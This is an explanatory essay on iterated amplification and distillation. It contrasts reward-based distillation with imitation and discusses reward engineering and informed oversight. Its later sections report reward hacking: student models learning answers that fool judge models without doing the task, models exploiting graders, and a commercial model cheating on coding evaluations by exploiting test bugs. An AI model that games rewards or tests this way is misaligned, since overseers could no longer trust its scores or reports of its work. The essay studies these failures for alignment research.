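# Alternatives to reward-based optimisation in iterated amplification and distillation

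## What are amplification and distillation, and where does a training signal come in?

Iterated amplification and distillation is a proposed way of training an AI system to do work that people can neither do nor check by themselves. Paul Christiano devised it as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as the people responsible for them intend. The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person works on a problem with many copies of the current AI model, and the team does better than one copy alone. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to do the team's work faster and with fewer resources. Copies of the student then replace the old copies on the team, and the cycle repeats.

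The person and copies together teach or judge the student, so the team is called the "amplified overseer". The team can score the student's work, and training can then push the score up. This score is a reward, and the student can exploit any flaw in it. Because of that risk, researchers have looked for ways to do distillation without a reward, or to optimise the reward less strongly.

### Tasks without a training signal

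Training a model on a task requires a signal that distinguishes good performance from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In a board game, a short program can check who won. Driving a car "well" can't be checked by a program, but a person can judge the driving or demonstrate it. Designing a city's transit system is harder to evaluate because one person can't take in all the relevant facts, human judgements about such designs may be far from the best possible, and evidence about how a design turned out takes about ten years to arrive. Economic policy and the security of a large computer network raise the same difficulty.

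The usual workaround is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the real goal. For example, user satisfaction probably tracks long-term benefit to people reasonably well until a capable system starts maximising it. Christiano and colleagues warn that the system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Copying a human expert carries less of this risk, because the model follows a person's actual behaviour. But a model that only copies people will not do much better than they do, and people aren't good enough at the tasks in question. Amplification is meant to keep the safety of copying while giving the model better behaviour to copy.

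### The loop, step by step

In pseudocode the scheme is very short:

```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

H is the human and A is the current model. Amplify(H, A) is the team of H and as many copies of A as H wants to use, with aids such as external memory. Distill trains a new, fast model with that team as its teacher.

Suppose the aim is a personal assistant better than any human one. At the start A is random and useless, so the team amounts to the person alone. The first student, A[0], learns from that person to write emails, plan meetings and so on, about as well as the person does. (This already assumes imitation learning well beyond what existed when Christiano proposed the scheme.) A[0] has no new skills, but it runs faster than a human and can be copied. The person gives the client's recurring meetings to one copy, the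 lunch order to another and the household budget to a third, then combines the results. The team's decisions are better than the person's alone, but they take much more work to produce. Distillation then trains A[1] to reproduce the team's decisions using only the computation of a single model. The person then works with copies of A[1], and A[2] learns from that team.

Christiano and colleagues worked this out in detail for question answering. The human receives a question, writes a subquestion, gets an answer from a copy of the model, and repeats this a fixed number of times before giving a final answer. To compare two rival transit plans, the human might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The student sees only the original question and the final answer, so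 it doesn't have to reproduce the breakdown and may reach the answer by a quite different route.

Each round of amplification needs to produce only a small improvement. If ten copies working together do 10% better than a single copy, the student still has something to learn. The copies can work one after another when a task can't be split into parallel parts.

The training signal comes from the team itself, with no outside measure of a good answer. What counts as good depends on which subquestions the human asks and how the human weighs the replies. This includes value judgements, such as how much risk a city should accept for a cheaper railway. Christiano and colleagues hoped the student would learn those judgements along with the skill. Their tests could not show whether it would, because they used toy algorithmic problems with a program standing in for the human.

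The argument for safety is inductive. If A[0] behaves as intended, a team of people and copies of A[0] should too. If distilling that team into A[1] adds nothing harmful, A[1] should also behave as intended, and the same reasoning applies to each later round. Both amplification and distillation can fail, because a team of well-meaning assistants can still produce a bad plan, and a student can pick up habits in training that its teacher never had. The scheme also assumes that a person with enough helpers and enough time can become arbitrarily capable by delegating.

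### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

This kind of loop has worked very well in board games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose neural network takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead through many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The search uses p to decide which moves to examine and v to judge the positions it reaches. During training, each search ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds and produced new move probabilities, π, that were usually better than p.

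Training then moves p towards π. A better p makes the next search stronger, which gives p a new target. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano maps this onto his own scheme. The search amplifies the network, and training the network to predict the search's choice is distillation.

The search adds a great deal. Silver and colleagues rated the finished network at 3,055 on the Elo scale when it simply played its most probable move, and at 5,185 with search. A gap of 200 points on that scale means winning about three games in four, so 2,130 points is enormous. It is also a hint that distillation loses something, since after 40 days of training the student was still nowhere near its teacher. (Some of the gap has a duller cause: the rated program had five seconds per move, far longer than the searches the network learned from.)

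*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) gives a concrete example of a single turn of the loop, using the board game Hex. The researchers call their version Expert Iteration. They first trained a network to imitate an ordinary tree search, and it became about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then used the network to steer the search, and the combination won 97% of games against the ordinary search. Steering halved the search's speed, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary search given twice as many simulations, which won only 56%.

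The analogy with amplification is limited because amplification has no external objective like the result of a Go game. Christiano and colleagues name this as the key difference between their method and Expert Iteration. The rules of Go settle who won even if both sides play at random, and that result grounds v and, through it, the whole loop. The nearest substitute in amplification is that the human answers the simplest questions without help. In the comments under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano grants that the Go program is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable.

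He also would not want to use tree search as the amplification step in the real world, because he expects searching ever harder for ways to achieve a simple goal to go wrong. He suggests letting a well-meaning model "think longer" as a safer way to improve it.

### HCH, the idealised limit

According to Christiano, the loop would produce HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", if distillation were perfect and the rounds never ran out. In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that same person would if they also had the machine. The person can therefore consult a copy of themselves, who can consult further copies, without limit.

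This works only if each copy asks simpler questions than the one it received. Someone trying to prove a theorem might ask for three lemmas, and the copy working on the first lemma might ask for smaller ones, until a copy receives a statement it can prove without help. If the person passes every question on unchanged, the chain never ends and nobody does any work. The tree also grows quickly. If it is ten levels deep and everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, it contains about 1.1 billion people.

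HCH can't be built, and if questions can lead back to themselves, more than one machine may satisfy its definition. Some of those machines are bad. For example, an answer so persuasive that the person who reads it repeats it word for word would count as a correct prediction of that person. It is also unsettled whether HCH would be very capable, since that depends on whether hard problems break down into pieces a person can handle in a short time. HCH serves mainly as a target. Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, their trained agent "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

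The loop approaches that target if Distill trains the student to copy its teacher. If Distill instead trains the student to maximise the score its teacher gives, the loop approaches whatever output a person, advised by other such students, would rate highest. These two limits can be very different.

### Distill is an open slot

The pseudocode does not settle how the next model is trained. *A space of proposals for building safe advanced AI* lists four ways to train it from the same amplified overseer. The model can imitate the overseer, seek its approval for each action, maximise a reward function the overseer specifies, or try to win debates against it. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger likewise counts "imitative" and "approval-based" amplification as separate proposals.

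In the transit example, imitation trains the student to read the two plans and write the assessment the team would have written. With inverse reinforcement learning, a program studies how the team handles many such cases, infers a reward from what the team seems to value, and uses that reward to train the student. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the student writes its own assessment, the team scores it, and training makes high-scoring assessments more likely.

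Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but did not expect it to be the usual choice. They suspected that in many important applications people would learn a reward function from the team and train the student to maximise it, so the dependence on a reward can't be dismissed as a feature of an unusual variant.

### Three things called optimisation

Arguments about this slot keep using the word "optimisation", and it has three meanings that are easy to run together.

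*Loss reduction* is the most mechanical. Training computes a number, the loss, and gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers it. Almost every modern neural network comes out of this process, whatever it is learning. For a single Go position, the loss that Silver and colleagues use is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is +1 or −1 depending on who won the game, θ stands for the network's parameters, and c is a constant. The first term grows when v mispredicts the winner, the middle term is lowest when p equals π, and the last term penalises large parameters. The network cannot lower any term by finding a better move than the search did.

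*Reward maximisation* means training a model so that its outputs score as highly as possible. Training adjusts θ to raise the average of r(y), where y is an output that the model produces and r(y) is its score. Like loss reduction, this usually involves gradient steps. An imitation loss is lowest when the model matches the teacher's behaviour, but reward maximisation can push the model away from that behaviour. If the teacher's own answer would score 0.90 and some strange answer scores 0.99, training pushes towards the strange one, whether or not it is good.

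In *run-time search*, a finished system compares possible actions and picks one that scores well. The AI safety company Conjecture calls this "direct" optimisation in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. In "amortised" optimisation, a network that has learned from many solutions during training maps a new situation straight to an answer. In AlphaGo Zero, the tree search is direct and p is amortised.

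Whether a model is trained on reward does not determine whether it becomes an optimizer itself. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training on a reward need not produce a "reward optimizer", meaning an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Conversely, Conjecture raises the possibility that training only to reduce loss could produce a network that searches internally, if searching is the best way to predict the right answers. Conjecture thinks this would be difficult within one pass through a fixed-depth network and less difficult when a model can write text and read it back, but is quite uncertain.

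AlphaGo Zero involves amplification, distillation and a training signal, so people describe it in different ways. Silver and colleagues call their approach "pure reinforcement learning", while Christiano points out that the network's move probabilities (p) and value estimate (v) are both learned by supervised learning, which means matching given targets. Both descriptions are fair, because training updates the network by reducing a loss, but the goal of winning enters through the search that the network copies. A student trained purely by imitation can therefore still inherit a reward from its teacher.

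Christiano uses "reward engineering" to mean setting up a reward so that a student which scores highly also behaves well. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, the researcher Rohin Shah commented on Christiano's post about reward engineering and asked whether anyone has to solve that problem. He thought it would have to be solved for iterated amplification with current systems, because the distillation step would use optimisation, which needs a reward signal. But it might not be necessary "if we move away from optimization", or if people build systems by some other technique.

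Shah's remark doesn't make clear which kind of optimisation he means. If he means loss reduction, the claim looks too strong, since a student can learn by gradient descent from its teacher's answers alone. (Shah may have had a broader idea of reward in mind. The post he was discussing treats imitation as a form of reward engineering, perhaps with the student trying to fool a second network that learns to tell its work from the teacher's.) If he means reward maximisation, the claim is true almost by definition, and copying the teacher already counts as moving away from it. If he means run-time search, a finished system that never searches could still have learned everything it does from a flawed reward.

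## Why does training on a reward require the reward to be right first?

In reward-based distillation, the amplified overseer grades the student's answers without having to write its own. The student reads a question Y and proposes an answer X. The person and model copies that make up the overseer then answer the question "How good is answer X to Y?", which they can split into subquestions like any other. Their answer is a number, which training uses as the reward.

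### The update rule

William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, writes the training step with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning from scores. Let p(X) be the probability that the student answers X, and let s(X) be the team's score for that answer. Whenever the student produces an X, training moves its parameters a little way in the direction

s(X) ∇ log p(X)

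The second factor is the change in the parameters that makes X more likely. The score sets the length of the step, so an answer that gets 0.8 earns a step twice as long as the same answer would at 0.4. If all scores are positive, every sampled answer gets a push upwards. But probabilities have to add up to one, so over many samples the higher-scoring answers gain at the expense of the rest. (Implementations usually subtract a baseline, roughly the score the student would expect to get, so that a below-average answer becomes less likely straight away.)

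The quality of X affects this rule only through s(X). The team's deliberations are also not differentiable, so the only way to find out which answers score well is to sample answers and collect their scores.

In the comments on William_S's post, Christiano writes that he usually has reinforcement learning in mind for distillation, except perhaps in his post on AlphaGo Zero. Rohin Shah found this puzzling because reinforcement learning normally deals with long sequences of actions, where it is hard to work out which early actions led to a later reward. In distillation, the student gives one answer and gets one score. Christiano replied that the student still writes its answer one word at a time, so the same algorithms apply, but that one could equally call it a "contextual bandit" problem. In such a problem, a learner sees a situation, picks one option and receives a reward for that option.

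In a one-step problem, the score has to include everything that matters about the later consequences, because the student never learns from what happens years later. Christiano accepts this. Nobody can train an agent by trial and error over 40 years, so he wants the overseer to predict the long-run effects and include the prediction in the reward. To grade a transit plan, the team would have to forecast a decade of use.

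Wei Dai, whose questions drove much of this debate, asked Christiano why the student should train on the team's scores and not its answers, since the team can answer Y itself. People normally use reinforcement learning because nobody can demonstrate the task, because scoring is easier than demonstrating, or because they want to beat the demonstrator. To Dai, none of these reasons seemed to apply when an amplified overseer can show the student what to do. Christiano defended the reward on grounds of performance, saying he could not see how a system trained only on demonstrations would be competitive unless reinforcement learning turns out to add nothing.

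It is also less clear how a reward-based loop keeps improving than how an imitation-based one does. A student that gets better at choosing moves in an Atari game doesn't automatically get better at judging them, and the next round needs a better judge. William_S answers that judging has parts, which training can improve. To decide how good a move is, the team might ask a model for the most useful information about the move's consequences. Another score can reward useful replies, and better information leads to better judgements of moves. However, the team then has several scores to get right.

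### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base a research programme on a similar idea in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They train a reward model, a network that learns from a user's feedback to predict how highly the user would rate a behaviour, and then train an agent to maximise the predicted rating. When the user can't rate the behaviour alone, agents from the previous round help the user rate it.

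Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading each draft would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each helper's task is easier than writing the novel, and each helper was trained with its own reward model. Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling and describe it as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of supervised learning or imitation.

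The helpers here only assist with judging, so the method depends on judging being easier than doing, which is often true. For example, a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can be extremely hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. For yes-or-no questions, recognising the right answer is as hard as giving it, although Leike and colleagues think judging becomes easier than answering if the user also asks for an explanation.

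The judgement also has to cover everything. If no helper checks some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of one round's helpers lead to larger mistakes in the next. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small example of a helper going wrong. The researchers were training a model to critique answers, and based part of its reward on how closely its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, that part of the reward rose "unreasonably" while the reward for outcomes fell. They patched the similarity check only after seeing the problem.

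### What the reward has to get right

Christiano stated the reward engineering problem in general form in 2016. An agent A is being trained, and a second agent H is smarter than A and makes good decisions. In amplification, H is the team. After A acts, the people in charge use the record of what it did to calculate a reward between 0 and 1, with as much help from H as they like. The problem is to choose that calculation well.

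Christiano suggests that an imperfect reward may be enough if it captures people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell". If two outcomes earn the same expected reward, A should have no way of predicting which one people would prefer.

He saw three ways to produce such a reward. In direct supervision, H looks at what A did and estimates how good it was. This is the scheme William_S described. In imitation learning, H does the task and A learns to produce similar behaviour. This has its own difficulties, especially when H is much more skilled than A. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the reward from H's behaviour.

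Behaviour can be a poor guide to preferences, though. Suppose H always builds a tall, stable tower of blocks quickly. A is clumsier and has to give something up, but H's behaviour doesn't show whether a slow tower is better than a short one, because H never had to choose. A more basic difficulty is that an inferred reward function that grades records of behaviour is just another direct supervisor, with all the same weaknesses. Christiano therefore thought direct supervision was more promising than inferring rewards from behaviour, unless somebody resolved that more basic difficulty.

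### Informed oversight

The main weakness of direct supervision is that A may have information about its own output that H lacks. In Christiano's example, A is asked for an original picture but copies an existing one with some changes. H may give the copy full marks despite being much smarter than A, because A needs only one source to make it, while H would have to check every existing picture to rule out copying. Christiano calls the task of giving H the information A has "informed oversight".

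H can easily detect copying if A looked up the source while drawing, because H can see what A looked at. If A memorised the source during training, the copy is somewhere in millions of parameters, and H may have nothing to inspect. One could also train A to explain its work and point out similarities to existing pictures, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower A's score, so this aim can conflict with training A to score well.

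Dai could not see why original art was worth this much worry, but Christiano's later example has higher stakes. A user wants an agent to protect a computer network and gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack. An overseer who can't follow what the agent is doing can't tell a safe network from one that only looks safe. Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano again objected that this would hurt performance, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that must avoid them all will lose to one that can use them. Amplification might eventually help the overseer understand those actions, but by then a more capable agent would have found subtler ones.

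This remains an aim of current safety work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the demanding goal of "amplified oversight", meaning oversight as good as a person could give if they understood every reason behind an output and could reflect on it without limit.

### Comparisons, and scores that cost too much

Even an overseer with all the relevant knowledge may be bad at assigning accurate numerical values to outcomes. Christiano imagines someone measuring the effect of a cup of coffee on Alice by estimating her happiness a year from now, first with the coffee and then without it, and subtracting. Each estimate might easily be off by five points out of a hundred, while the coffee might matter by only a tenth of a point, so the result would be almost entirely noise.

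He proposes asking the overseer to compare two actions instead. The overseer gives a number C(a, a′) for how much better action a is than a′, with C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). He hopes that the error in a comparison shrinks along with the real difference between the two actions.

This turns training into a zero-sum game in which two agents each propose an action, and one receives C(a, a′) while the other receives C(a′, a). The game has an equilibrium even when the overseer's preferences are inconsistent. If the overseer prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin, no set of scores can express those preferences, but at equilibrium each agent proposes each plan a third of the time. An agent at equilibrium at least won't do anything clearly worse than another option it could think of. This deals with noise and inconsistency, but it doesn't help when the overseer confidently prefers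 the worse action.

The computation required is another obstacle. If a team of model copies needs ten times the student's computation to grade one answer, grading every answer makes training take about eleven times as much computation. Christiano's remedy is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and the overseer scores only some of them. Grading one attempt in a hundred would add about 10% to the computation. For the other 99, the student has to rely on what it can infer, using easily computed stand-in scores as hints. Shah worried that a few real scores might not contain enough information to determine what the overseer wants. And if a learned approximation of the overseer fills the gaps, the student can also exploit the approximation's errors.

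### Dai's argument

Christiano knew that a powerful agent might look for actions that exploit the reward. He mainly hoped that the overseer would be smarter than the agent and could see part of its thinking, so the overseer could catch an attack while the agent was still planning it.

Dai pointed out that a student can learn to exploit a flaw in the overseer without planning to. Suppose the overseer rates some kind of answer too highly. Over a long training run, the student will sooner or later sample an answer of that kind by chance. The high score makes such answers more likely, so they come up more often and are reinforced again, until the student gives them with high probability. Reading the student's thoughts may reveal no intention to exploit the flaw, because the search for high scores happens in the training process. This can happen even if the student is not a "reward optimizer"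 in Turner's sense. It also weakens the idea that a reward only needs to be right as far as the agent can tell, since the agent can end up exploiting a flaw it doesn't know about.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose nearly all the student's answers to some question are good, and the team scores each of them 0.9. One bad answer scores 1.0, and at the start the student gives it one time in a million. In an idealised, smooth version of training, each answer's weight is its starting probability multiplied by exp(score × t), where t is training time in arbitrary units. The bad answer draws level with all the good ones together when

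0.000001 × exp(1.0 × t) = exp(0.9 × t)

which gives t = ln(1,000,000)/0.1, or about 138. Halfway there, at t = 69, it still makes up only about one answer in a thousand, and a spot check of a hundred answers would probably miss it. By t = 184 it makes up 99%. The average score climbs from 0.9 towards 1.0 the whole time, which looks like steady progress.

The bad answer's initial rarity gives little protection in this model because the crossover point grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. If the bad answer had started at one in a billion, the crossover would have come at 207. The size of the scoring error matters far more. If the bad answer had scored 0.91, the crossover would have come at about 1,382.

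William_S agreed with Dai and thought imitation had the same problem. By "imitation" he meant letting the teacher search for the highest-scoring answer, which Dai and Shah both objected is not really imitation. He saw two possible remedies. The team could spend more effort checking each new sample as training goes on, so that longer checks catch flaws that quick ones miss. Or it could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He described both as IOUs, meaning that they still had to be worked out. Dai wondered about choosing at random among the high-scoring answers instead of taking the top one, an idea known as quantilisation.

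Another reply was that training changes a model slowly, so an overseer could look back through earlier versions, find the last acceptable one and retrain from there. Dai objected that even a slow and stupid search eventually finds every flaw if it has enough computing power, and that an overseer that has learned to catch one class of attack still has to deal with all the others. The idea's defender conceded that it fails if the student can reach a flaw without passing through anything that looks wrong.

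Leike and colleagues give a reason to think the reward need not be right before training starts. When researchers froze reward models for Atari games and trained new agents against them, the agents learned to exploit the models, and the predicted score rose while the real game score collapsed. If people keep giving feedback during training, they have a chance to correct a loophole after the agent finds it. The reward then doesn't have to be right until the agent reaches the flaw, but somebody has to notice the flaw. In a video game, they can compare the predicted score with the real one. They have no similar check when an amplified overseer wrongly gives an answer top marks.

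### Evidence from trained models

Current reward models have flaws of this kind. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the reward model. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did worse than chance on some kinds of exploit, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several much smaller ones in most categories. The test was fixed, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on these rewards would learn to exploit the flaws.

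Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the effects of training models on grades from other models. As a stand-in for the truth, they used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, which they called the "gold-standard" judge. It graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Smaller models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its grades, and three student models then trained against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed very well with the gold standard on ordinary answers (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Even so, all the students were doing badly with the gold standard by the end of training, though most had reached the highest possible grade from their own judge. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it, and neither did giving the judge a marking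 guide for each question or penalising students for drifting from their starting point.

A student built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained with a judge that reasons before grading learned to write answers that the judges rated as excellent but that did not do what the user asked. The researchers saw this consistently in the hundred or so outputs they inspected. Before they read the outputs, judges that reason had seemed to solve the problem, because their students also scored highly with the gold standard. The same student beat its opponent about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5. It had never trained against GPT-4.1 or directly against the gold standard.

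This is the most worrying of these results for amplification. The student was far smaller than the judge it fooled, so a smarter overseer is not enough by itself. However, the judges saw only finished answers, so Liu and colleagues did not test the other half of Christiano's hope, an overseer that can also see how the student arrived at its answer.

Comparisons did no better in a smaller experiment by the same researchers. Each answer's reward was the share of the student's other answers to the same question that it beat. The student trained with a non-reasoning judge exploited the judge badly, and the one trained with a reasoning judge again learned to deceive. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on how much a model repeats itself, which is one way to inflate a judge's score. The repetition score was 11.51 for the original model, 13.58 after training with an earlier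 rubric-based method and 7.52 after training with comparisons and a planned order of tasks. But repetition is only one sign of exploiting a judge. The method also introduced the comparisons and the task order together, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the comparisons.

*Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of Dai's argument. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on maths problems, with a judge model's verdict as the only reward, and tracked 14 known kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before training, they measured how often the student produced each kind and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded empty answers at each training step.

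The student exploited its judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first fake to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, while the fake the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The time until exploitation began was also nearly inversely proportional to exposure. This closely matches the process Dai described, which involves only sampling and reward. In several runs a second fake later overtook the first, and each time it was one the judge accepted more often. In the toy calculation, too, a head start matters early on, but the fake with the higher score later overtakes.

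The student may take a long time to learn to exploit a flaw, though. The untouched student produced any of the 14 fakes only 19 times in 174,760 answers and did not learn to exploit any of them in 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant the fakes in its earlier training data. The smooth calculation misses this delay because real training can reinforce only answers the student gives. Each run drew 76,800 samples, so a flaw with a one-in-a-million chance per sample would have had about a 7% chance of appearing at all. By a rough extrapolation from their figures, unplanted fakes would have needed thousands of steps to dominate the student's answers.

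Two other findings are less comforting. The more accurate of two related judges was the one that students exploited more often, in three runs out of three on hard problems against one out of three. And all the exploitation happened on hard problems. There, an accepted fake is often the only one of the student's eight attempts to earn anything, so each reward moves the student further, by a factor of about 2.6. Hard problems are exactly what amplification is for. (The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

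A judge's flaws can sometimes be found without planted fakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with an accidental failure in an ordinary training run. The student collapsed into writing short opening phrases and no solution, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept rewarding them even though it had the correct answer to compare with.

Training on rewards may also make models more inclined to exploit scoring in general. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave the same tool-using tasks to DeepSeek-V3 and to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling with additional reinforcement learning. The exploit rates were 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that calls the comparison "suggestive". That seems right, since it covers only one pair of models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained models on documents describing what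 a grader prefers, such as one style of Python code over another, and checked whether the models' own code changed to match. Models that had previously trained on reward hacks changed more than the originals did, although the documents never mentioned those hacks.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had similar trouble in June 2026 when it tried to evaluate a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks and works out the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result was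 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual practice; 71 hours with the cheating attempts excluded; and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. The result is weaker evidence about training than the laboratory experiments, because METR tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating to any particular reward. METR also believes that the prompts and task wording can affect how often the model cheats.

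## Can the student copy the amplified overseer instead?

The team of a person and model copies can both grade answers and write its own, so a student can learn by imitating what the team writes, which is called imitation-based distillation. In the comments under William_S's post, Rohin Shah describes the basic version, in which the team answers many questions and the student trains on the question-answer pairs, with no scoring at any step.

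### Training on answers

The usual loss for this kind of training is the cross-entropy. For a question Q that the team answered with A, it is

−log p(A | Q)

where p(A | Q) is the probability that the student would give the same answer. With natural logarithms, a student that gives the team's answer a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A language model writes its answer one word at a time, so the loss is a sum with one term per word. The student therefore learns something from every word the team wrote, whereas a score is a single number for the whole answer.

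Suppose the team answers a question with A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. The student's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it also gives A 70% of the time. If it gives A 99% of the time, the loss rises to 1.39. The loss measures only how closely the student matches the team, so even if B is a mistake, a student that copies the team perfectly will make that mistake as often as the team does.

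Copying also removes the process that worried Wei Dai. In the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-million bad answer came to dominate because the team scored it slightly too highly. Training with cross-entropy doesn't use the team's scores. If the team doesn't write the bad answer, any probability the student gives it is taken from answers the team does write, so training reduces that probability.

The student is trained only to match its teacher, so any lasting improvement has to come from amplification. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes the loop as a recursive algorithm in which people answer the easiest tasks and the model trains on its own solutions to tasks at each harder level.

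Evans and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication. A model that knows single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and then splitting those. This takes many calls to the model, and in general the number of calls can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The loop avoids most of them because the model has already learned to answer the smaller questions directly. But they expect learning to be harder, because the model trains on its own answers instead of verified ones.

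### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested this kind of distillation with four processes running in parallel. In their notation, H is the human, X is the student and H′ is a second model that learns to imitate the human's part of the work.

1. H answers a question by putting subquestions to X, as described earlier. The system records every decision H makes.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict the subquestions and final answers that H would write.
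3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

H′ imitates the human, H, to save human time. It only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the question outright. But X keeps changing during training, so H′ keeps receiving kinds of reply it hasn't seen before, and H has to keep supplying new examples. X also learns from H′ rather than directly from H, so any errors in H′ can end up in X.

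The researchers chose five small computing problems, used a hand-written program for H, and counted how often training had to call that program.

| Task | What the student has to answer | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables? | 6,000 |
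| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links lie between two points in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of the values stored under all the codes that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The program could look up single facts, such as where one round of the shuffle sends one item, and these lookups were always correct. It had to get everything else from X. When X's replies contradicted each other or didn't determine an answer, the program answered "?".

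Training began with problems of size 8 (a shuffle of eight items, for example) and worked up to size 64. The size went up by one whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. H′ and X had produced those answers together, so even the decision to increase the size didn't depend on knowing the correct answers.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on correct answers, with the same gradual increase in size. X learned almost as quickly, with "at worst a modest slowdown". The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program. The low number of calls is the most encouraging result in the experiment, because the calls represent human work.

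The trade-off was that the total computation per question roughly doubled, because producing one training pair took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trained on each pair about ten times. The researchers produced the pairs on a separate machine during training, so the runs took no longer.

### Permutation powering by hand

A permutation σ is a fixed shuffle, which sends every item to a definite place. Take the numbers 1 to 8 and let σ send

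1 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 7 → 1 and 3 → 8 → 5 → 3

The student gets the question "What is σ¹³(1)?", meaning where 1 ends up after 13 rounds of the shuffle. The program splits such questions with two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, the program first asks X for σ⁶(1). The right reply is 4. It then asks for σ⁶(4), and the right reply is 6. Finally it looks up σ(6), which is 2, and gives 2 as the answer. (This is easy to check. The number 1 returns to its starting place every five rounds, so 13 rounds have the same effect as three: 1 → 4 → 6 → 2.)

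At the start of training, X's answers are random, so this procedure produces nonsense for σ¹³. It already works for σ² and σ³, however, because those need only lookups. To find σ³(1), the program looks up σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 6 and σ(6) = 2. Once X has learned to copy such answers, the program and X together can compute powers from 4 to 7. For σ⁶(1), the program queries X for σ³(1), gets 2, then queries it for σ³(2) and gets 4. Once X has learned to copy those answers too, they can compute σ¹³, and two further stages cover powers up to 63.

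For any power above the third, the program needs at most two replies from X and one lookup. Without X, applying the same rules recursively would take 13 lookups for σ¹³ and 63 for σ⁶³.

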